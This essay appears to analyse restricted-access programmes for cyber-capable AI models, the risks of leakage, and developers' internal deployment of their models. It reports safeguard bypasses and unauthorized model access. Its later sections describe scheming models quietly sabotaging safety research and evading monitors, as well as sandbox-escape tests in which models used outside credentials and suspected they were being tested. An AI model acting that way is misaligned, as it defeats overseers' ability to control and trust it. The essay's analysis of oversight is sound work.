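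The difference matters more in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox and has worked closely with Anthropic, reported that the new version roughly doubled the older one's results in finding vulnerabilities.

Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also benefit from Mythos without any verification, through Claude Security, a product that runs the model in the background. A user selects a collection of code, and the product returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. The user cannot give Mythos instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm. This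 is plausible, but a list of flaws would also help an attacker who had stolen another company's code, so the rule that customers may scan only code they own is important too.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

The Cyber Verification Program is the main way for a security team to get direct access to Mythos. Until October 2026, it had one tier and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, and each includes Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

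| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
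| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An administrator applies once for the whole organisation. The application includes the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, proof of the administrator's identity and a description of the security work. For Defense Access, the organisation must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and replaces its API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will need phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys.

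Red Team Access requires evidence of competence. An established testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Applicants must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, and applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without new approval for current models.

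Anthropic may reject a genuine company's application. The possible reasons it listed in October include that the company's main business is outside cyber defence, that Anthropic cannot confirm the company's identity, and that the company operates in a legal environment where someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

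After approval, an administrator of an Enterprise or API account must assign access to the model to particular roles or workspaces. If a Red Team or Specialized customer on the API exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic) and physical damage. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

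Approval normally covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent research into flaws that it reports responsibly. A company that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the applicant's staff operate Claude and the customer receives only finished work, and for "constrained" products, whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. For cybersecurity, at least, Anthropic can therefore approve a partner without vetting each of its customers, provided that those customers cannot direct the model.

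None of the cyber tiers relaxes the biology safeguards. To have them relaxed, an organisation must apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government for professionals in life-sciences research and development. When Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported the first participants in August, Fable was blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, so most researchers in those fields had to use Opus models. Organisations can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for this work.

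### The 30-day retention rule

Anthropic stores customers' prompts to Mythos and the model's responses for 30 days by default so that it can check for misuse. This lets its staff review conversations that its automated systems flag. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi noted that customers also had to accept 30-day retention to use Fable 5, the public version, at its launch.

The main exception concerns zero data retention, under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. An organisation already exempt from the rule for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the cyber programme without retention, as long as the use is internal. A company cannot use the exemption for a constrained product it offers.

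Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that would keep the records in a customer's own cloud storage and run automated monitoring on them there. Until it is available, only organisations with an exemption can join the programme through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, because Bedrock does not support the human review of flagged conversations that the programme requires by default. Anthropic has agreed not to keep these organisations' conversations, so the safety of their use depends more heavily on vetting, which may not be a sufficient safeguard.

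### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April, OpenAI limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security website. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red adds authorised penetration testing, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research.

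Whether a user meets fewer refusals depends on the model as well as the tier. OpenAI published these combinations at the end of November:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer | Fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer |
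| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer, with separate approval |

A Blue customer must therefore choose between OpenAI's newest models with ordinary refusals and older models that refuse less. OpenAI changes these combinations often. Around 21 November, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only to Red users and was working on extending them to Blue users. Nine days later, it offered them to Blue users too, but only in organisations that also had Red approval.

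Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. An organisation's administrator submits its application, and OpenAI may ask about the organisation's identity, cybersecurity capabilities and intended work. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. A prospective red team can better judge whether it will qualify from Anthropic's list of documents than from OpenAI's criteria, which leave more to the reviewer's judgement.

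An approved organisation must enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and on most newer models the user must also turn it on for each request. This makes it less likely that a customer-facing application will accidentally run with fewer refusals.

OpenAI bans customers from reselling Daybreak access, passing it on to others or building it into products for outsiders. OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* describes a separate route for companies that want to serve customers of their own. These partners can build OpenAI's capabilities into a product with limited functions and selected outputs, or run a service in which their own trained staff operate the model. Anthropic makes a very similar division.

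To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs Daybreak Red approval, and OpenAI must also approve it for that particular model and verify its security set-up. For API access, the organisation must use a dedicated project with Daybreak Red enabled and connect from an approved internet address. Daybreak approval alone does not give a customer zero data retention, and a project that has it also needs a system called Private Safety Processing.

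### A hospital applies to both companies

A hospital might have a security team of twelve, two of whom run penetration tests on its network. The team's most routine job is reviewing and repairing the code of the hospital's patient website, and it needs no approval to use AI models for this. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra will both assist under their ordinary safeguards. If the hospital has an Enterprise plan with Anthropic, the team can also have Mythos 5.2 scan the code through Claude Security.

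If a hospital team finds a suspicious program on a ward computer and wants to know what it does, public models may refuse to help, because this is malware analysis. At Anthropic, the hospital would apply for Defense Access and could expect an answer in about two days. If approved, it could analyse the program with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable cybersecurity model. OpenAI's matching tier, Blue, is less generous, as it would give the team fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra.

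Data retention could be a problem for a hospital, because its logs and files may contain patient details and Anthropic would keep its Mythos conversations for 30 days unless it already had an exemption. The hospital's team could remove those details first, which takes time during an attack, or keep using an older model that is not subject to the retention rule but may refuse the work.

The two penetration testers need a higher tier. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, the hospital would have to document its security programme, name the testing team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It would also need certificates for the testers, public evidence of their work or a redacted report from an earlier test. Because it operates critical infrastructure, it would have to supply its listing in the relevant sector registry. While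 it waited for a decision, it could use Defense Access if it qualified. It would probably not get Specialized Access, because running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify.

With OpenAI's Red tier, the testers could use GPT-5.6 Cyber and would get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. Their ten colleagues, as Blue users in the same workspace, would then get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra. The hospital would still need separate approval from OpenAI to use GPT-6 Cyber.

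Many hospitals hire outside testers instead. In that case, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply, and the firm needs approval both for its own tier and for client work. The hospital could not lend the firm its account, because Red Team users must belong to the team named in the application. OpenAI also prohibits customers from sharing access with third parties.

If a neighbouring clinic asked the hospital's testers to check its network, Anthropic would treat the clinic as a customer and require separate approval for a managed service. OpenAI allows tests on someone else's systems if the owner has explicitly authorised them, but it also limits Daybreak to internal use and forbids using it for customers. The hospital would have to ask OpenAI whether helping the clinic counted as internal work.

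## Whether vetting users is a sufficient safeguard

The hospital's certificates, registry listing and identity checks would tell a developer who was asking for the model. To justify handing over a version with fewer refusals, the developer has to believe a good deal more than that. This is the argument that OpenAI calls "trust-based access" and may rely on alone. Written out in full, the case for selective access has four premises:

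1. Approved users will not cause severe harm with the model.
2. Access will not pass to other people through stolen accounts, insiders, contractors or resale.
3. Defenders gain more from early access than attackers gain from leakage.
4. The people left out are not made worse off.

OpenAI's wording covers everyone who gains access, so the first two must both be true to satisfy it. The other two concern whether restriction is a good policy, which a developer could get wrong while complying with its framework.

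The idea predates the 2026 programmes. Toby Shevlane argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers should offer controlled use of a model through a cloud service instead of distributing the software, so that they could limit what users do with the model and stop them from modifying it. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where firms must establish who their clients are. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should run similar checks on customers who develop advanced AI.

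### Whether approved users will cause severe harm

OpenAI defines severe harm as a catastrophe on about the scale that Anthropic's first policy described. Very few companies with a registered address and a reputation to lose would deliberately cause one. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks also deter misuse somewhat, because an investigator can trace it to a named customer.

Developers mostly vet organisations, but individuals use the model. An employee with a grudge or a debt doesn't share the employer's interest in keeping a good reputation, and an identity check reveals very little about intentions. OpenAI's own examples show how hard trust is to test. To check that refusals hold, it could hire attackers, pay bounties to people who get round them, and run benchmarks. The only test it lists for trust-based access is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse. That test finds a bad user only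 after the abuse has started, and it depends on monitoring, which OpenAI treats as a separate argument.

This objection is weaker because the bar for severe harm is high. One angry employee using a model that writes very good exploits could ruin a company but would struggle to do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The premise, as OpenAI words it, is therefore fairly safe for cybersecurity, but only because smaller crimes fall below the bar. It is less safe for biology, where one person might need the model's help only a few times.

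### Whether access stays with the approved users

Unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat group had been using it. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

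The group did no known damage, mainly because these particular users did not intend any. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they built simple websites with the model and had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Bloomberg reported that they were still using Mythos Preview about two weeks after the launch, and VKTR, a trade publication, noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut them off.

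The evidence for a more alarming report is much weaker. In June, Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cited one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Semafor could not establish which organisation it was or how it gained access.

Stricter vetting of partners would not have prevented the April incident, because the gap was among Anthropic's own suppliers. Partners' accounts can also be stolen. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports on 27 cases, investigated by the security company Elastic, in which malicious software stole login details. On average, attackers used the details eight minutes after infection. Attackers can also steal the data that keeps a user logged in, which lets them in without a password. Anthropic's requirement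 to replace API keys weekly would limit how long a stolen key worked, but attackers could still use it before it was replaced.

People can also get access through resellers. Brokers have sold access to ordinary Claude models in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and some set up shell companies abroad to sign business contracts, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*. None of these cases involved a restricted model. The vetting for Mythos should stop most of these brokers, because a shell company would find it harder to provide certified testers and a client reference than a billing address. It may not stop a government willing to run a real security firm for a few years.

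Vetting Mythos users also doesn't fix weaknesses in Fable, the public version of the model. Anyone who gets around Fable's safeguards gets some of what Mythos users applied for. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic believed the US government had acted against both versions because it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive considered the problem minor and refused to fix it.

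### A simple leakage calculation

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A rough calculation shows why he might think so. Its numbers are invented, except for the 50 and 200 organisations, which are about how many Project Glasswing had before and after its June expansion.

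Suppose 50 organisations each have 20 users, and each user independently has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of the account or giving access away. The chance that none of the 1,000 users leaks access in a year is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. In general, with *N* organisations, *u* users in each and a yearly chance *p* per user, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *u*).

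| Invented assumptions | 50 organisations | 200 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 users each, 0.1% a year | 63% | 98% |
| 5 users each, 0.1% a year | 22% | 63% |
| 20 users each, 0.01% a year | 10% | 33% |
| 20 users each, 1% a year | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of the three numbers, so halving any one of them has the same effect. The chance per user, *p*, still matters most because it is the least certain. A developer knows how many organisations it has admitted and can cap the users in each, but it can only guess at *p*, and the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

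The assumption that accounts leak independently is also doubtful. If a single event with a 0.1% yearly chance exposed all 20 of an organisation's accounts at once, the chance of a leak would fall to 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200, but each leak would be much bigger. The formula also covers only approved users. If 200 people at the developer's contractors could reach the model too, each with the same 0.1% chance of leaking it, there would be an 18% chance of a leak through them even if every partner's security were perfect.

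Under the first row's assumptions, the average number of leaks rises from one to four a year as the programme grows to 200 organisations. At that size, it makes more sense to ask how long each leak lasts. If the developer notices each of the four leaks within a day, outsiders get at most four days of use in total. If each leak lasts two weeks, as the April leak reportedly did at a minimum, they get 56 days.

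Vetting can make leaks rarer, but on most of these assumptions it is not enough on its own for 200 organisations. The developer also needs to notice unusual use quickly, which is hard because an intruder in a stolen account can look just like the employee who owns it. It is harder still for customers with zero data retention.

### The defenders' head start

Some leakage may be acceptable if defenders use their early access to repair a lot of software. Mozilla is the best example. By 21 April, two weeks after the launch, it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla owns the code, employs people who can repair it, and can send the fixes to its users.

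Open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers, have moved far more slowly. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found an estimated 23,019 flaws in open-source software, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to an Anthropic update quoted in *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026). By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to its public tracker, quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

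Five months into the programme, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, counted 202 repairs, or 0.8% of the findings. Only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. These percentages make the programme look worse than it is, because many of the findings are possible flaws that the model flagged and nobody has checked, and because the count leaves out what partners fix in their private code. Still, 202 repairs across open-source software is fewer than Mozilla made in one browser.

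The computer security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of repairs suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked people to trust it. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since it gives users time to update before attackers learn about a flaw. The industry's convention, as Anthropic describes it, is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair becomes available if that is sooner. But the convention doesn't help outsiders find out how many of the 23,019 flaws are real.

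Early access gives defenders a head start on a flaw only if the repair reaches users before attackers get a similar model. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI designated its first Critical model less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared, although the two companies' tests are not directly comparable. If the head start lasts about five months, defenders could publish and repair a flaw found in the first month on the normal schedule, but one found in the fourth month could still be unrepaired when the next model arrived.

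OpenAI also restricts its most capable cyber models, so the more worrying date is when attackers can download a comparable model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that open-weight models had already closed much of the gap. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, was competitive with American models only one or two months older on structured security tasks. However, it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

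By June, two outside evaluations had found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August its developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

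The gap was wider on a longer test, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed reports that GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 steps, the newer open-weight Kimi K3 completed 17, and the leading American models completed 28.5. Later steps are harder, so the step counts understate the American lead. Defenders probably have more time before attackers can download a model like Mythos than they had before a rival company built one, though perhaps not much more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers recent gains in cyber ability part of a long trend rather than a sudden jump. If so, other developers have a good chance of following.

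It is hard to say how much attackers would gain from a leaked account in the meantime. A criminal group called CyberCartel attacked more than 400 Latin American institutions using Claude and xAI's Grok, and apparently not Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*. When one model refused, the group tried another. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described another attacker who relied on DeepSeek and made little use of Western models. These cases weaken the claim that criminals need a restricted model. They also show that refusals on public models don't stop determined criminals, which is a good reason not to give everyone a stronger model.

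Special access would also help defenders less if public models already did what they need. OpenAI evidently thinks public models don't. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that the company designed GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer of the higher-risk tasks that both attackers and defenders carry out. Anthropic reported a drop in blocked requests for Fable 5.2, which suggests that the previous version blocked many. The drop doesn't show how many of those requests came from defenders, so estimates of how much legitimate work vetting makes possible still rest mostly on the companies' judgement.

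### Who is left out

Whether exclusion makes anyone worse off depends on the alternative. A small business with no security staff was probably better off with Mythos Preview restricted than if everyone had been given access in April, because its attackers would have had the model too and would have known better how to use it. The business also received the 271 Firefox repairs without having to apply for access.

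The comparison is less favourable once access leaks or rivals catch up, because large companies will have had months to repair their systems and small businesses will not have done the same work. Lindner expected AI-driven attacks to hurt smaller companies disproportionately and saw "no chance" of keeping up without using AI for defence. Published repairs can also put organisations that install updates late at risk, because attackers can study the changes to work out what the flaw was.

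Open-source maintainers have a different complaint, which is that some of them get extra work from a model they never asked for. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs, according to the update quoted by longform.social. Anthropic plans to give maintainers of critical projects priority as it expands the programme, and many partners already use Mythos Preview to write repairs as well as find flaws. This should help, but volunteers still have to find time to read each repair before accepting it.

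Organisations outside the United States also risk being cut off by an American decision. The June order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Two weeks later, the US government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" US firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). A foreign electricity company could pass all of Anthropic's checks and still lose access. Glasswing also favours widely used code, so it is less likely to cover a records system used only by hospitals in one small country.

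The premise that nobody is made worse off is therefore the weakest of the four, at least for people who depend on software that no partner maintains. Developers could help these people without giving everyone access, by paying for repairs or offering more products like Claude Security.

### Commercial interest

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Although OpenAI competes with Anthropic and was also running a restricted cyber programme, his criticism of the publicity had some merit, as Willison had also remarked.

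Restricting access has other commercial uses. It builds relationships with large customers such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare, which joined OpenAI's Daybreak in its August expansion and planned to use the models to protect their own clients. It also makes a model harder to copy. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, conducted through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Keeping out such accounts protects Anthropic's sales and prevents others from reproducing the model without its safeguards.

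However, Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for two months and subsidised its partners' use of the model. A profitable policy can also be safe, and profiting from it doesn't make any of the premises false. But the company judges those premises itself, and commercial pressure can push it towards releasing a model as well as withholding it. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for general access to Mythos-level cyber capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 the following week, with classifiers meant to block those capabilities. By that Friday, the government had ordered Anthropic to restrict the model because of a reported way to bypass the classifiers.

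## Use inside the developer

A developer's own staff have usually been using a new model for weeks or months before vetted customers receive it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Staff get access by working for the developer and don't have to supply the registration numbers and client references required of those customers. At most thresholds, the frameworks' safeguards against misuse also don't apply to staff.

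### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment means the use of a model by the developer's staff for practical work, but published definitions differ on what counts. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, defined it in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. That clearly separates staff from customers, but it also covers a safety researcher attacking the model in a sealed test environment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also includes models that are already public if staff use a version with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters, so internal deployment can continue long after release.

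OpenAI distinguishes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) partly by what the model can access. In the research stage, OpenAI can't yet be confident that a model will behave well, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and now trains frontier models without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the policy. OpenAI deliberately gives up much of the containment at this stage because the model needs access to the company's code to repair it. Safety then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

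Staff trials before a launch are hard to classify as either testing or internal deployment. If a hundred employees do their ordinary work with next month's model to see what goes wrong, the company is running a test, but the emails and the code are real. It makes sense to count this as internal deployment, since the model has the same access and could do the same damage as it would outside a trial. A red team that gives the model invented tasks in a sandbox is still testing. The two can be hard to separate in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI described faults it had found in a model during "limited internal use", but its main example came from an evaluation.

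### What staff need before they can use a new model

OpenAI requires a safety review before internal deployment to assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it, but OpenAI doesn't specify when either must happen. The safety review covers more models than the Preparedness Framework's rule on large-scale internal use, but OpenAI has published no standard that a model must meet to pass.

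Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Automated systems then check how staff and their agents have used the model. Sandboxes, classifiers that block certain actions, and reviews of proposed code changes act before any harm is done.

It is less clear how firmly Anthropic has bound itself. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objected that the compliance framework supplementing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If he is right, Anthropic could weaken its internal review without breaching that framework, though his objection doesn't show that the review is lax.

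Google DeepMind's framework ties its requirements for staff use to particular thresholds. Google could therefore give thousands of employees access to a new Gemini model that had reached neither AI research threshold under the normal staff controls, unless its periodic review of stealth risks led it to add safeguards.

### The case for a separate threshold

The first argument for setting a threshold at internal deployment is that staff get access to a model's dangerous new abilities before the public does. Safeguards that take effect only at release therefore don't cover the period when people know least about the model.

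The internal version may also lack the public model's refusals, since researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* suggests that a malicious employee could use such a version to plan a large cyberattack or persuade a well-behaved model to hand over its own weights. The employee would also have access that outside customers lack. Refusals offer less protection against someone who can switch them off, so the developer would need controls on people and permissions as well as on the model.

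Internal use can also speed up the development of the next model. Suppose staff have a model for four months before its release, and it doubles the pace of their research. By launch day, they will have done eight months' worth of research at the old pace. In general, speeding up research by a factor of *s* for *g* months gives the company (*s* − 1) × *g* months of extra progress before any release threshold applies. Delaying a model's release to protect outsiders can therefore bring forward a more dangerous model.

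Developers already use their models this way on a large scale. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its code. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed that it had increased the share of computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure measures how much faster research goes, since a company can write far more code without learning more from it. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was well below the ability of its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. METR's outside tests were consistent with that. So the reason for setting a threshold based on research speed is partly to have one ready before a model reaches it.

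Another risk is that the model itself can't be trusted. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a developer that unknowingly gives research work to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. As the model helps build its successor, it gains access to more computing power. It could also sabotage safety research with small changes, such as altering a few results or leaving out an inconvenient one. This would be hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer in advance in research. Monitoring for conspicuous actions, like copying files to an outside server, might miss it.

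Anthropic's August risk report supports part of this argument. It claims that misalignment that is already known or appears only in certain contexts is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. If so, a framework that applies its strictest rules to external release would work well against misuse by strangers but poorly against misaligned models.

### Concentrated power

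In its report, Apollo also raised concerns about what the company itself might gain. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. If a model could do their work, the leading company could use it to extend its lead and build a next model that did the work even better. The company would also have a reason to sell less to outsiders, because rivals could learn from what it sold. Apollo feared that such a company could accumulate economic and political power without anyone outside noticing, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

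For a company to gain political power through internal use of its models, automated research would have to produce compounding gains, rivals would have to fall behind, and the company would have to turn its technical lead into power before governments reacted. The last step seems the least certain, since a government can inspect, regulate or seize a company in its territory. But a government could react only if it knew what was happening. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that governments and the public generally lack basic knowledge of how developers use their models internally.

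Researchers disagree about whether companies would keep models capable of AI research internal. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to do so, and only 20% expected public release. One participant thought companies would keep the largest model and sell cheaper ones trained from it, partly because that makes the original harder to copy. Others pointed to reasons companies might not keep the models internal, including pressure to earn money, employees who leak, and a culture of boasting about new capabilities. These are predictions from a small sample.

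Commercial pressure to release models has been strong so far. Anthropic began selling Fable to the public about two months after it announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, whereas Apollo worried that companies would keep models for their own use. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these reasons apart, though, because a company keeping a model for itself could also cite safety.

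Apollo's recommendations go well beyond a single threshold. Developers would test for scheming before internal use and give staff different levels of access according to need. One internal body would oversee deployment decisions and another would monitor use. The developer would also plan with governments for emergencies, and before internal deployment it would write a system card and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. A government that received the card would learn of the model months before the public did. The card would also be another confidential document that a spy could steal, so the choice of recipients would matter.

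### The reply that internal use is needed to find faults

Developers can answer that internal use is itself a safety measure, because no test perfectly reproduces real work. A model may behave well in a one-hour evaluation and badly on the third day of a long task, and the developer will discover this only by letting someone use it. It is much better to find such a fault while a few employees are using the model under close monitoring than after a million customers have it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes this argument from the company's own experience.

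This is a good argument for a small first trial but a weaker one against having any internal threshold, because a threshold can allow a trial and still require safeguards before wider use. Internal use also does not stay small. A model that writes most of a company's code has access to nearly everything the company builds, and employees who depend on it will resist losing it.

The argument also depends on effective monitoring. Anthropic's recent tests give some grounds for optimism about the models' own behavior. Anthropic tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of these only by escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than any earlier Claude model, except its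 twin Fable 5.2, to express suspicion that it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real work, which is another reason to monitor that work closely.

People who want a threshold for internal use and people who value employee trials can both accept a monitored trial by fifty employees, followed by a review before the number rises to five thousand. They would still disagree about who should conduct the review and whether outsiders should test the model before the review.

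### The 2025 survey

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside testers had finished their safety evaluations before or after broad internal deployment. Its table of answers from Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI shows only two responses to this question and doesn't make clear which companies gave them. One company said outside testers had finished their evaluations of situational awareness, scheming and hacking before broad internal deployment, and the other said they had finished afterward.

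At least one of the three companies gave a new model to much of its staff before outsiders had finished testing it. The company could have done its own tests first, which would make this less reckless, but the outside tests came too late to influence the decision to deploy the model internally.

The institute also asked what safety testing each company required for broad internal deployment, and which safeguards:

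| Company | Required testing | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | Formal risk management, less strict than for external release | Misuse protections, limited access to helpful-only models, 30-day logs, analysis of all use, live monitoring |
| xAI | No formal requirements | 30-day logs |
| OpenAI | Referred to its rule for models at Critical | Referred to the same rule |

Nobody verified these answers, and Zhipu's long list may describe its policy better than its practice. OpenAI's answer was the least informative for 2025, since the company had no model at the Critical level then. The table excludes Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has changed its rules since it answered, and the other two companies that answered may have done so too.

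Later reports of outside testing often don't make clear whether it took place before or after employees began using the model. Help Net Security reported that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, but hundreds of employees could already have been using the model by then. A system card could settle this by giving the dates when internal use began and when each outside test ended.

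### How long staff have a model first

A system card's date usually shows when outsiders got the model, not when staff did, and developers have disclosed only rough figures for how long staff had a model before release. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Staff may have used the model for practical work during only part of that time, although the six months are often taken as the length of GPT-4's internal period.

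In a more recent case, OpenAI had used the long-horizon model it discussed in July 2026 internally for more than ten weeks without a public release. Transformer calculated that one of the model's unwanted actions happened at least ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed it, and the public still had no access to the model at the time of the disclosure. During those ten weeks, the model also produced a mathematical result, which OpenAI announced about two months before it disclosed the model's misbehavior.

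### The pause of a long-horizon model

OpenAI built the model to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026, the company announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. A small number of employees had access to the model, and OpenAI monitored their use.

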